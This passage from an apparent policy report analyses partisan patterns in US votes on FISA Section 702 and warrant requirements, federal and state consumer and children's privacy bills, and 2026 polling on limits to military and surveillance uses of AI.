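Agencies can also buy Americans' data. A phone app may pass its user's location to an advertising company, which sells it to a data broker, which sells it to the government. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get extended records of a phone's location from the phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. The NSA later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic. A 1986 law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government voluntarily, but it doesn't cover most brokers.

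Privacy advocates call this the data-broker loophole, and it covers the purchases Amodei cited when Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it 219–199 in April 2024, with support from 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats, a majority of the Republicans who voted and a little under half of the Democrats. The Biden administration opposed the bill, and the Senate never voted on it.

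This vote is some of the best evidence that a limit on surveillance can win support from both parties, because the measure reached the floor as a standalone bill and would have stopped something agencies were already doing. But Republicans were voting to restrict a Democratic administration.

### Voters changed places between 2006 and 2013

Polls provide the clearest evidence that people support surveillance more when their own party holds the White House. In January 2006, under the Republican president George W. Bush, 75% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats found the NSA's surveillance program acceptable. The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in June 2013, under the Democratic president Barack Obama, days after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. This time, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats found the surveillance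 acceptable.

| Share calling NSA surveillance acceptable | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006, Bush president | 37% | 75% | 38 points, Republicans higher |
| June 2013, Obama president | 64% | 52% | 12 points, Democrats higher |

The two questions were worded differently. The 2006 question described the NSA listening to calls and reading emails between people in the United States and abroad, without court approval, to investigate suspected terrorists. The 2013 question described secret court orders to track the call records of millions of Americans. Mentioning a court may have reassured some Democrats, and dropping the focus on suspects may have put off some Republicans. But the wording probably didn't produce the whole reversal, since Democrats moved up 27 points and Republicans moved down 23.

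Gallup used different wording that same month and found much lower approval, 49% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. Democrats were again more supportive, so the wording seems to have had a large effect on how many people approved but little effect on which party approved more.

Public opinion on surveillance also changed under a single president. Pew found that approval of the government's phone and internet data collection fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% the following January, as newspapers published more of Snowden's documents. Voters were therefore responding to news about the program as well as to who was president.

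House Democrats broke with their voters on the bulk collection of phone records, a program run under a Democratic president. In Pew's poll, 64% of Democratic voters called the program acceptable. A few weeks later, in July 2013, House Democrats voted 111–83 (57%) for an amendment to stop it. Republicans opposed the amendment 134–94, and it failed 205–217.

### Renewals from 2008 to 2024

The House votes on Section 702 fit the hypothesis poorly at first and much better later.

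| House vote | President | Result | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, creation | Bush (R) | 293–129 | 105 of 233 (45%) | 188 of 189 (99%) |
| 2012, renewal | Obama (D) | 301–118 | 74 of 185 (40%) | 227 of 234 (97%) |
| 2018, renewal | Trump (R) | 256–164 | 65 of 184 (35%) | 191 of 236 (81%) |
| 2024, renewal | Biden (D) | 273–147 | 147 of 206 (71%) | 126 of 214 (59%) |

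Members' support for surveillance has not simply depended on whether their party held the presidency. Democrats were slightly less supportive under Obama than under Bush, and Republicans backed Obama's renewal almost unanimously. Republican support fell in 2018 even though a Republican was president. Democrats did not become the more supportive party until 2024, when their support doubled and Republican support dropped by 22 points.

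By then, the FBI had used FISA to monitor a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and the Justice Department's inspector general had found significant inaccuracies in its applications. The FBI obtained those orders under a different part of the act, not Section 702, but the episode destroyed many Republicans' trust in the people who ran both. In 2024, Trump urged Republicans to "KILL FISA". A court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had improperly searched Section 702 data for suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and for people arrested at racial justice protests, so each party could find its own supporters among the people searched for.

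Votes on requiring warrants are a more direct test of party divisions over surveillance than votes on renewing Section 702, because a member of Congress can support renewal and still want a judge to approve searches for Americans' communications.

| House vote on a warrant requirement | President | Result | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, spending-bill amendment | Obama (D) | Passed 293–123 | 158 of 187 (84%) | 135 of 229 (59%) |
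| 2018, substitute for the renewal | Trump (R) | Failed 183–233 | 125 of 180 (69%) | 58 of 236 (25%) |
| 2024, amendment to the renewal | Biden (D) | Failed 212–212 | 84 of 210 (40%) | 128 of 214 (60%) |

Between 2018 and 2024, Democratic support for a warrant fell by 29 points and Republican support rose by 35. The 2024 amendment to require one failed on a tie in the House, so one more vote in favor would have added it to the bill. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, voted no. He had criticized the FBI's searches as an ordinary member but said that classified briefings he received as speaker had changed his mind.

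The 2014 result doesn't fit because Democrats overwhelmingly supported a warrant under their own president, a year after Snowden's leaks. But that amendment restricted only one year's spending, and negotiators dropped it from the final law, so a yes vote carried less risk than it did in 2018 or 2024. Democrats may also have cared more about surveillance in general at the time, and Trump's presidency may later have made the subject more personal for both parties.

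### Eight weeks in 2026

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years, so the next deadline fell under Trump. He had changed his mind, and by April 2026 he was asking Congress to renew the authority. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes him crediting it with military success in Venezuela and Iran.

Some Republicans changed their position along with Trump. In December 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, told Bloomberg Government that it was "important to get the warrant requirement" (*Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants*, 2025). The following June, he moved to pass an extension of the law without one, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. The fall in FBI searches could also explain his change, but the timing fits the hypothesis.

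Enough Republicans held out to defeat Johnson's first attempts. Overnight on April 16, the House rejected a five-year plan 200–220, as House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series III* (2026) records. It then refused 197–228 to take up an 18-month extension without changes. In the second vote, twenty Republicans voted no and four Democrats voted yes, according to Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority*. That vote was on the terms of debate, which the minority party almost always opposes, so it shows more about Republican dissent than about Democrats. Congress then passed a short-term extension to the end of April.

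On April 29, the House passed a three-year renewal 235–191. The Washington Examiner's *42 House Democrats bail Johnson out on three-year extension* (2026) reports that 22 Republicans opposed it and that, without Democratic help, Johnson could have lost only one Republican vote and still passed the bill. The bill required FBI agents to get a lawyer's approval, but not a warrant, before targeted searches for Americans' data, and to send a written justification for each search to the intelligence director's office. It also set prison terms of up to five years for intentional misuse. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, objected that it relied on the FBI's director, Kash Patel, "to be the check and balance against Kash Patel", as NOTUS reported.

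Johnson had won over some Republican holdouts by adding a ban on a central bank digital dollar, which they feared the government could use to monitor spending. Senate Republican leader John Thune had already said that a bill with this ban could not pass the Senate. The Senate sent back a 45-day extension without changes, and the House passed it 261–111 on April 30. Republicans voted 166–26 in favor and Democrats 94–85, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 30, 2026* (2026).

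On June 11, Johnson brought up another unchanged extension, this time for three weeks. It needed a two-thirds majority but failed 198–218, short of even a simple majority. *House Rejects Short-Term Spy Law Extension Ahead of Friday Deadline* (Worcester and Richman, 2026) reports that 190 Republicans and seven Democrats voted in favor, while 19 Republicans and 199 Democrats voted against.

| House vote, 2026 | Proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
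|---|---|---|---|
| April 16–17 | Debate on an 18-month extension | 2% | 91% |
| April 29 | Three years, with new search rules | 20% | 90% |
| April 30 | 45 days, no changes | 53% | 86% |
| June 11 | Three weeks, no changes | 3% | 91% |

Republican support hardly changed. Democratic support rose by 33 percentage points in a day, between the votes on a three-year extension and a 45-day one, and then fell by 49 points over the next six weeks. The rise is easy to explain, because the 45-day extension committed Democrats to much less and kept negotiations going. Length can't explain the fall, because the June extension was even shorter. At least 87 of the 94 Democrats who voted yes on April 30 did not vote yes on June 11.

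### Bill Pulte's appointment

Between those two votes, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political loyalist, to be acting director of national intelligence after Tulsi Gabbard. In a joint statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026), Democratic leaders said Pulte had "no relevant national security experience", although the law requires the director to have such experience. They also said they could not support renewal without significant reforms. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, signed the statement although he had voted for the three-year bill in April.

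Republicans saw this as politics. Johnson accused Democrats of holding the program hostage, and Trump wanted a short extension so that he could choose a permanent director. But the Democrats' complaint was connected to Section 702. The director helps write the rules for targeting and searching, and the April 29 bill would have sent the FBI's written justifications to the director's office. A change of director can therefore weaken the safeguards even if the text of the law stays the same.

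Other things had changed too. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that, to get the extension through the Senate, Wyden had made a deal for the release of a secret court opinion on Section 702 within 15 days. The government had apparently still not published the court's order when the Congressional Research Service checked on June 22. Some Democrats may also have lost patience. But neither explains the speed and near-unanimity of the collapse as well as Pulte does, and Democratic leaders had named him publicly before the vote.

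Some of the 19 Republican opponents wanted the Senate to accept the three-year bill instead. Others, including Thomas Massie of Kentucky, wanted a warrant requirement. Massie said that the 19 had withheld their votes to protect constitutional rights (*House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers*, 2026). The Senate had voted on June 5 against opening debate on renewal, with seven Republicans joining the opposition (Silverio, *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

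### Collection after the lapse

Section 702 expired at the end of June 12 for the first time in its history, but the surveillance did not stop. The court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they run out. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that the certification lasts until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. The Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees had already urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill any gap.

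A Democrat could vote no in protest and expect collection to continue for another nine months, so the June vote is weaker evidence of opposition to surveillance than it looks. Republican holdouts used the same point to reassure colleagues. Keith Self of Texas said of the program, "It's not going to go dark." This backstop had also existed in April, so it doesn't explain why Democrats changed their votes, but it made changing them much less risky.

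Pulte's appointment had united Democrats who disagreed about the law itself. The Senate later confirmed Jay Clayton as the permanent director, which removed their objection to Pulte but brought back only some of their votes. Silverio reports that Senators Mark Warner and Mark Kelly supported renewing the law without a warrant requirement, while the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Murphy still refused to.

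In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of the Congress that begins in January 2027. Himes and Warner then pressed for renewal before the new members arrived. Himes warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Republican senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach the renewal to the yearly defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected to doing so without a proper debate and asked Congress to require warrants and close the data-broker loophole. Congress had not restored the authority by early December.

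### Why the privacy alliance keeps falling short

The alliance for requiring warrants has lasted through four changes of president. Its best-known senators are Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Lee of Utah and Rand Paul of Kentucky. In the House, Massie has worked with progressives such as Pramila Jayapal of Washington, who helped lead the 2024 warrant amendment. Progressives often cite surveillance of protesters, Muslims and immigrants, while libertarians tend to cite the Constitution and a general distrust of federal power. Both can support a warrant requirement because needing a judge's approval restrains the government no matter whom it targets.

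In 2026, Wyden and Lee again backed a broad reform bill. Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) dismisses it and a similar proposal, the SAFE Act, as repackaged ideas that Congress had rejected two years earlier. This is a fair description of the bills' contents, but it overstates how decisive the rejection was, since the House vote on a warrant requirement was a tie.

The alliance's main problem is that Democratic and Republican support for it rises at different times. In 2018, 125 House Democrats voted for the warrant proposal, and in 2024, 128 Republicans did. Together they would have made 253 votes, a comfortable majority, but each party gave more votes when the other held the White House. The comparison is rough, because the membership and the proposals had changed, but it shows that the House may be close to a majority even though it never reaches one.

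Leaders can also avoid a vote by offering another short extension, putting renewal in a bill that members feel they have to pass, or giving holdouts something else, as Johnson did with the digital-currency ban. Wyden's side needs a new law to get a warrant requirement, while defenders of the existing rules have usually needed only to keep them going. The lapse took away some of that advantage. The program's supporters now need a law too, because it will end if Congress does nothing before March. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

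### Party-line, cross-cutting or dependent on who governs?

"Party-line" isn't a very useful description of government surveillance because the voting pattern can change from one day to the next. On April 29 and June 11, most Democrats voted one way and most Republicans the other, but on April 30, majorities of both parties voted yes. In 2024, both parties mostly supported renewal, though Republicans were more divided.

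Before 2018, surveillance mostly cut across party lines in the House, and it still does among the most committed members on each side. Support now seems to depend more on who governs, which would explain the reversal on warrants between 2018 and 2024 and the Republicans' return to 90% support for renewal under Trump. The June vote suggests that Democrats respond to the particular officials in charge as well as to the president's party.

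This pattern could make a limit on government AI surveillance hard to pass even though each party has supported similar limits. Republicans would probably be most willing to restrict a Democratic administration, when Democrats were least worried about it. Some members don't follow this pattern. Himes and Warner both wanted to renew the authority under a Republican president they opposed, before their own party's new majority could rewrite it.

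## Where do the parties disagree on consumer privacy law?

Consumer privacy law limits what companies can do with people's data. Who is president affects the parties' positions on it less than it affects their positions on government surveillance. Leaders of both parties have written bills to create a national law, and most state legislators of each party in Jacobson and colleagues' survey supported privacy legislation. The parties disagree about how strict the law should be, whether it should replace state laws and who should be able to enforce it. Congress has considered three major bills since 2022 and passed none.

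### Two joint bills and the leaders who stopped them

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to becoming a comprehensive federal privacy law. It would have let companies collect only the data they needed to provide a product or for other listed purposes, such as security. The talks began among the senior Democrat and senior Republican on each of the two responsible committees, House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce. Democratic representative Frank Pallone, Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Republican senator Roger Wicker agreed on a bill, but Democratic senator Maria Cantwell did not join them. The House committee approved the bill 53–2 in July 2022.

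The Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, declined to bring the bill to the House floor, even though a Democratic committee chairman had negotiated it. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, explains that she sided with California leaders who objected to its overriding parts of their state's privacy law. She therefore acted for her state more than for her party. A coalition of 48 advocacy groups had asked her to hold a vote, and some influential California representatives told Kerry they would have defied her if she had.

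In 2024, Republicans stopped the American Privacy Rights Act, even though a Republican had helped write it. McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House committee, had drafted it with Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee. A House subcommittee approved the bill in May. Some Republicans then objected to its civil rights provision, which banned discriminatory uses of personal data. McMorris Rodgers removed the provision to satisfy them, but the bill lost support among Democrats and advocacy groups as a result. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, opposed letting individuals sue. Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold the full committee's vote, and it never took place.

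Opposition from states with their own laws also hurt these bills, according to David Saunders, a privacy lawyer interviewed in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). But the fight over civil rights was new. A House Republican staff draft had contained a similar civil rights provision in early 2022, and nearly every Republican on the committee voted for a bill with one that July. Two years later, such a provision helped stop a bill. AI bills in Illinois and Colorado had also lost Republican votes over discrimination provisions.

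### Preemption and the right to sue

The older of the two main disputes is over whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Maryland stops companies from selling residents' sensitive information, and California lets people delete their data from all data brokers in one step. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Pallone told a hearing in June 2026 that the latest Republican bill would end both protections. But the same bill would give new rights to people in states without a privacy law. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that Americans' protection now depends entirely on where they live.

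Republicans and most business groups want one national standard. The head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls the mixture of state laws unworkable in the long term. Most Democrats, privacy advocates and officials in states with strong laws want a federal minimum that states can exceed.

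Neither party's position on preemption is fixed, because the strength of the federal law matters too. Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to accept preemption if the national law protected people at least as well as Colorado's. CyberScoop's *House Republicans release national privacy legislation* raises the possibility that some Republicans may also object to overriding laws their own states have passed.

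The other dispute is over a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law. Suppose a fitness app shares its users' precise locations without the consent the law requires. Unless the law includes a private right of action, a user can only complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the state's attorney general and hope that one of them acts. Under the 2026 Republican bill, the company would get at least 45 days to fix the problem after being notified. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* notes that companies' right to this grace period has no expiration date.

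Democrats and consumer advocates want the right to sue because regulators can't pursue every violation. Business groups fear the cost of lawsuits that combine many small claims. If a court awarded $1,000 to each of 100,000 users of the fitness app, the company would owe $100 million. As a compromise, both joint bills allowed lawsuits but limited who could sue and when. Most Republicans on the panel accepted that compromise in the 2022 committee vote.

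Kerry argues that a federal law needs a bargain in which Democrats accept substantial preemption and Republicans accept strong protections and some right to sue. Both joint bills were versions of this trade. But preemption angers states with strong laws and lawsuits anger business, and each of these groups has influence over one party's leaders.

### A bill written by one party

Republicans on the House committee abandoned the trade in the third bill. In February 2025, they formed a working group to write a new bill instead of starting from the earlier ones. John Joyce, the Pennsylvania Republican who led the group, said one of its goals was a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans". The result was the SECURE Data Act, introduced in April 2026. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans.

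The bill would give people the right to correct and delete their data, and to opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of profiling used for important decisions. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026), the bill would apply to businesses that handle the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, and to some smaller ones that earn much of their money by selling data. A companion bill from Republicans on the Financial Services Committee covers financial firms.

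The SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill, would preempt state laws that relate to its provisions and would not let individuals sue. It would also restrict data collection less than the joint bills would have. A weather app, for example, needs its user's rough location but not their shopping habits, so its owner would have had trouble justifying the collection of shopping habits under the joint bills. The Republican bill would let the owner collect them after disclosing a purpose for which they were relevant, such as advertising, and users who didn't want the ads would have to opt out.

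Kerry describes the bill as close to the lowest common denominator of existing state laws. PYMNTS, citing a source who spoke to Politico, reported that the Republican draft closely followed Kentucky's law. Privacy advocates see this as a retreat. In *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, Null (2026) compares the bill unfavorably with its federal predecessors. Supporters don't see the similarity to state laws as a defect, since those laws are already in force and businesses know how to comply with them.

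| Bill | Who wrote it | How far it got | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Three committee leaders, one Democrat and two Republicans | House committee, 53–2 | Pelosi and California leaders |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Two committee leaders, one from each party | House subcommittee | Republican leaders and Cruz; Democrats after the civil rights provision was gone |
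| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Republican working group | House subcommittee hearing | Democrats and privacy advocates |

Republicans have drafted a privacy bill alone, after earlier bills were drafted jointly, which is direct evidence of division. The parties are also divided on substance, since the Republican bill drops the provisions Democrats had won in earlier talks. But a majority may start with its ideal bill and compromise later. Kerry calls the Republican text an "opening gambit", and the parties' leaders on the same committee reached a deal on children's online safety in 2026 after one party had started alone.

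Republicans weren't completely united either. At the June hearing, Kat Cammack of Florida said companies should need people's explicit agreement before sharing their data, which is stricter than the bill's rule for ordinary data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon doubted that online consent means much, since he often clicks "yes" without reading the policy. Privacy advocates make similar criticisms of the bill.

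The committee had not voted on the bill by the end of August. In late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that no bipartisan privacy bill had meaningful momentum. Bracy reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Pallone is in line to chair the House committee when Democrats take over Congress in January. Pallone helped write the 2022 compromise, so he has accepted some preemption before. But more states now have laws to defend, and any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

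### Privacy laws in Republican and Democratic states

While Congress failed to agree, 23 or 24 states passed comprehensive privacy laws, depending on whether Florida is counted. Florida's law applies mainly to companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Releases Updated Report on the State Comprehensive Privacy Law Landscape* counts 19 state laws from 2018 to 2024 and none in 2025. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed theirs in 2026, bringing the total to 23. Byte Back (2026) counts 24.

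Republican and Democratic states mostly started from the same text. Every state consumer privacy law except California's follows a template that lawmakers first proposed in Washington State, which never passed it. Virginia was the first to enact a version, in 2021. The template defines which data and businesses the law covers, lists people's rights and usually leaves enforcement to the attorney general. States have made it stricter or looser.

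ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* compares the four state privacy laws from 2026 and finds that the three Republican-led states chose versions friendlier to business. None of the four laws lets individuals sue over violations.

| State | Main size threshold | Time to fix a violation | Notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Data on more than 25,000 consumers | 45 days, permanently | No assessments of risky data uses |
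| Oklahoma | Data on at least 100,000 consumers | 30 days, permanently | Only exchanges for money count as sales |
| Louisiana | Revenue above $25 million, or data on at least 75,000 consumers, households or devices | 30 days, until the end of July 2027 | Public notice required before selling sensitive data |
| Vermont | Data on at least 35,000 consumers, or sensitive data on 3,000 | 60 days, until 2029 | No tracking people within 1,850 feet of a health care facility |

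The thresholds alone can give the wrong impression of how strict a law is. Alabama's threshold looks stricter than Vermont's, but Alabama exempts businesses with fewer than 500 employees if they don't sell personal data. Alabama also doesn't count many transfers for analytics and marketing as sales, so people can't opt out of those transfers. Vermont's law covers more kinds of sensitive data, including brain data and reproductive health data, and requires companies to disclose whether they use personal information to train large language models.

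Still, the laws don't divide neatly by party. Louisiana's grace period for violations ends sooner than Vermont's, and its definition of a sale is broader than Oklahoma's. Vermont's Democratic legislature passed one of the country's most protective laws without a general right to sue, so Democratic state legislators can evidently accept enforcement by the attorney general alone, at least when the law's other protections are strong. LexisNexis' *Consumer Privacy Remains Focus for State Legislators* reports that a Republican governor, Phil Scott, signed the Vermont law.

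Party control of a state also doesn't show how its legislators voted. A law from a Republican-run state could have passed with every Democrat in favor or every Democrat against. The pattern is better evidence that both parties are willing to enact privacy rights than that they agree on any particular bill.

Officials from both parties also enforce these laws. Vermont's attorney general became the 12th member of a bipartisan group of state privacy regulators, according to Law360's *State Privacy Enforcer Consortium Adds Vermont To Ranks*. Texas's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, has reached privacy settlements with companies.

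The gap between stronger and weaker state laws may be growing as states amend them. In September 2026, Delaware banned companies from selling sensitive data unless the sale was "strictly necessary" for something the consumer had requested. The advertising industry opposed the change, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, signed a narrower ban on selling the data of children under 13, according to Valley News' *New Hampshire bans sale of children's data* (2026).

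### Children's online safety

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have kept working together on children's online safety, although their cooperation in 2026 was uneven. In March, the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 measures into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it with only Republican votes. Democrats objected that it would override too many state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard, the same complaint they made about the SECURE Data Act.

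This time the two sides compromised. In June, Pallone and the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, announced a deal that let states pass stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The deal also added privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers. On June 29, the House passed the new version 267–117 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

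In *House Passes KIDS Act to Protect Children, Teens Online* (2026), Speaker Johnson called the House vote for the bill a significant bipartisan majority. Republicans held fewer than 225 seats, so more than 40 Democrats must have voted yes, but the total doesn't show whether most Democrats did. The committee's senior Democrat opposed the bill in March and later defended it on the floor, which is clearer evidence of cooperation.

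The House bill would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales. It would also require parental controls, including for AI chatbots. A rival Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would go further by giving platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harms that include eating disorders, depression and anxiety. Its sponsor is Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She and two Democrats, Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opposed the House bill as too weak.

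The main dispute was between supporters of two bipartisan bills. Free speech groups objected to the House bill for different reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would have to find out which users were minors and might collect identity documents or facial scans to do so (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). Users of all ages could then have to give up more data under a law meant partly to protect children's privacy.

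The Senate has also approved COPPA 2.0, a separate update to the law on children's data. It would require companies to get parental consent before disclosing a user's data when the circumstances imply that the user is a child, even if the company isn't certain. House Republicans preferred a looser test for smaller companies. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reports that in September a House subcommittee advanced a Republican bill on parental consent for social media, so some bills still start within one party.

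Preemption was easier to settle for children than for consumers in general, probably because Republican states also wanted to set their own rules. Texas, Utah and Louisiana, like California, have adopted requirements for apps or services that minors use. A federal law that preempted stricter state rules would have overridden Republican legislatures as well as Democratic ones. Guthrie also gave up less by agreeing to these terms for children than he would have by agreeing to them in the SECURE Data Act, which appeals to business mainly because it would set a single national standard.

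## Do voters divide by party over limits on AI?

Voters in both parties overwhelmingly want humans to control lethal force, and most want more regulation of AI. They disagree more when a limit would hinder the military, and far more when a pollster names the politician on the other side. In 2026 polls about military AI, the party gap ranged from zero to 64 percentage points, depending mostly on the question.

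### From a principle to a named dispute

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,976 adults that Morning Consult conducted for the think tank ITIF on February 25. This was one day after Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum and two days before President Trump denounced the company, so the results show what people thought before the president gave his supporters a clear cue.

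| View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 81% | 81% | 0 points |
| AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight | 77% | 73% | 4 points |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how their products are used | 73% | 65% | 8 points |
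| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 58% | 43% | 15 points |
| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| AI-powered mass surveillance is too dangerous | 63% | 45% | 18 points |
| Oppose using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 57% | 29% | 28 points |

Respondents can easily agree that a human should decide, because the question doesn't mention anything they would have to give up. The question about companies' responsibility adds a mild conflict, since companies would set limits "even if the government wants to use them differently".

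In the next question, respondents chose between letting companies ban certain uses and requiring them to give the military full access to ensure national security. Support for the companies was 15 points lower among Democrats and 22 points lower among Republicans than on the question about responsibility. Most Republicans agreed with the principle, but fewer than half sided with the companies when national security was the alternative.

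The Anthropic question adds a real company, a penalty and a conflict with the administration. Among Republicans who knew about the dispute, 44% called the penalty necessary for national security and 39% called it overreach. The party gap was only 3 points wider than on the general trade-off. If about a third of the sample belonged to each party, sampling error could shift any of these gaps by about 5 points, so the 3-point increase could easily be due to chance. The rise from 8 to 15 points is more likely to be real.

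The content of the questions explains these results better than party cues do. The gap was as wide on the mass surveillance question, which named no company, as on the question about Anthropic. Many respondents also had little chance to learn which side their leaders were on, since 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot.

Still, it is hard to fully separate respondents' views of a policy from their reactions to the party behind it, because they probably knew that Republicans were running the government. In a 2025 Pew poll cited by The Washington Times (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Some of these gaps might shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, as the partisan gap on NSA surveillance did between 2006 and 2013.

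### After Trump denounced Anthropic

The party gap hardly changed between February and March on the most similar questions, which suggests that Trump's attack did not quickly change what Republicans thought about the policy. From March 6 to 8, Data for Progress (2026) surveyed 1,251 likely voters online for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes warrantless surveillance. In that survey, 27% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans agreed that the government should be able to compel AI companies to give the military unrestricted access to their technology. In the February survey, 28% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans had supported using emergency laws to force companies to comply. The wording and samples differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

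Data for Progress also asked whether the government should be able to compel access for "analyzing citizens' personal data". Among Republicans, 40% agreed and 52% disagreed, so they were much more willing to override a company for military operations than for surveillance of Americans. Apart from the use of the technology, the two questions had almost the same wording, but their introductions differed. The one on military access mentioned China and Russia, while the one on personal data mentioned location tracking, web browsing and phone records.

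But voters divided by party when a pollster named both sides. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters, conducted March 8 to 12, and names no outside sponsor. The pollster told respondents that Anthropic limits military uses to prevent misuse, while Hegseth says AI companies have a duty to support national defense without conditions. Democrats sided with Anthropic 78% to 4%, and Republicans sided with Hegseth 62% to 14%. These figures contradict Change Research's statement that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines".

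Party cues probably explain much of this 64-point gap, since respondents had to choose between a member of Trump's cabinet and a company Trump had called "radical left". But the question also gave Hegseth's argument, and people had had two more weeks to hear about the dispute. None of these polls isolated the effect of the names, which a pollster could do by showing the names to only a random half of respondents, much as Cohen varied the party labels on his welfare plan.

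Republicans who sided with Hegseth did not necessarily come to favor autonomous weapons. From May 27 to June 25, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. It asked about an international treaty to ban AI-powered weapons that can fire "without a direct human command". The program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that 59% to 87% of Republicans and 62% to 90% of Democrats supported the treaty, depending on the state or district. In the program's national survey of 2,509 adults in February, 81% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats supported the treaty, and 79% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats wanted a new federal agency to oversee AI.

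The program chose most of its policies because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties, so its list can't show how often the parties agree about AI. Its respondents also read about each proposal before answering, so they may have known more than ordinary voters do.

Some voters also hold views on autonomous weapons that seem inconsistent. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from March 20 to 23, 52% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Yet at least 90% of each party said a human should be required to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people. At least 42% of Republicans must therefore have been comfortable with autonomous weapons and also wanted a human to make that decision. They may have been thinking of weapons that find targets and then wait for approval, or they may not have noticed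 a conflict.

| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, February | Support a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human command | 82% | 81% | 1 point |
| Data for Progress, March | Government may compel AI access to analyze personal data | 23% | 40% | 17 points |
| Fox News, March | Comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons | 27% | 52% | 25 points |
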